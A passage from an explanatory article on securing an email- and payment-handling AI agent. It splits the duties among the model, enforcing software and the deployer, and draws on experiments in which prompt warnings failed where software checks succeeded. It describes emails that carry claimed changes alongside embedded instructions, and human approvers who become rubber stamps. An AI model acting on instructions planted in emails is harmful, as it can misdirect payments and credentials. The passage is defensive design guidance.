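The model should handle the work that needs judgement. It should recognise when an email contains a claim that something has changed, keep that claim separate from any instruction that comes with it, and tell the user when an important detail comes from memory. It should not deny an event just because it has no record of it.

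The software around the agent should handle anything that must happen every time. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence for this, since the agent failed with a warning in its prompt and passed once software enforced the check. Similarly, in PinTrace, a safety instruction did almost nothing, but a list of safe versions helped every model. The software should look up registry dates, compare them with the model's cutoff, and refuse to pay a new account until someone has recorded a confirmation. It should also log what the agent checked and when.

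The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, has to supply information that the model and the software can't get on their own, starting with today's date. Claude's apps have supplied the date through the system prompt, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, but those prompts don't apply to the API. The deployer also provides and updates the list of known contacts and the company's current policies. Only the deployer can estimate *L*, because it knows what the agent's passwords open and how large its payments are.

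The deployer must also name someone for the agent to ask. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends small steps that people can review, but an accounts clerk who receives fifty questions a day may start approving them without reading them. *d* for that check then falls towards zero even if an attacker does nothing.
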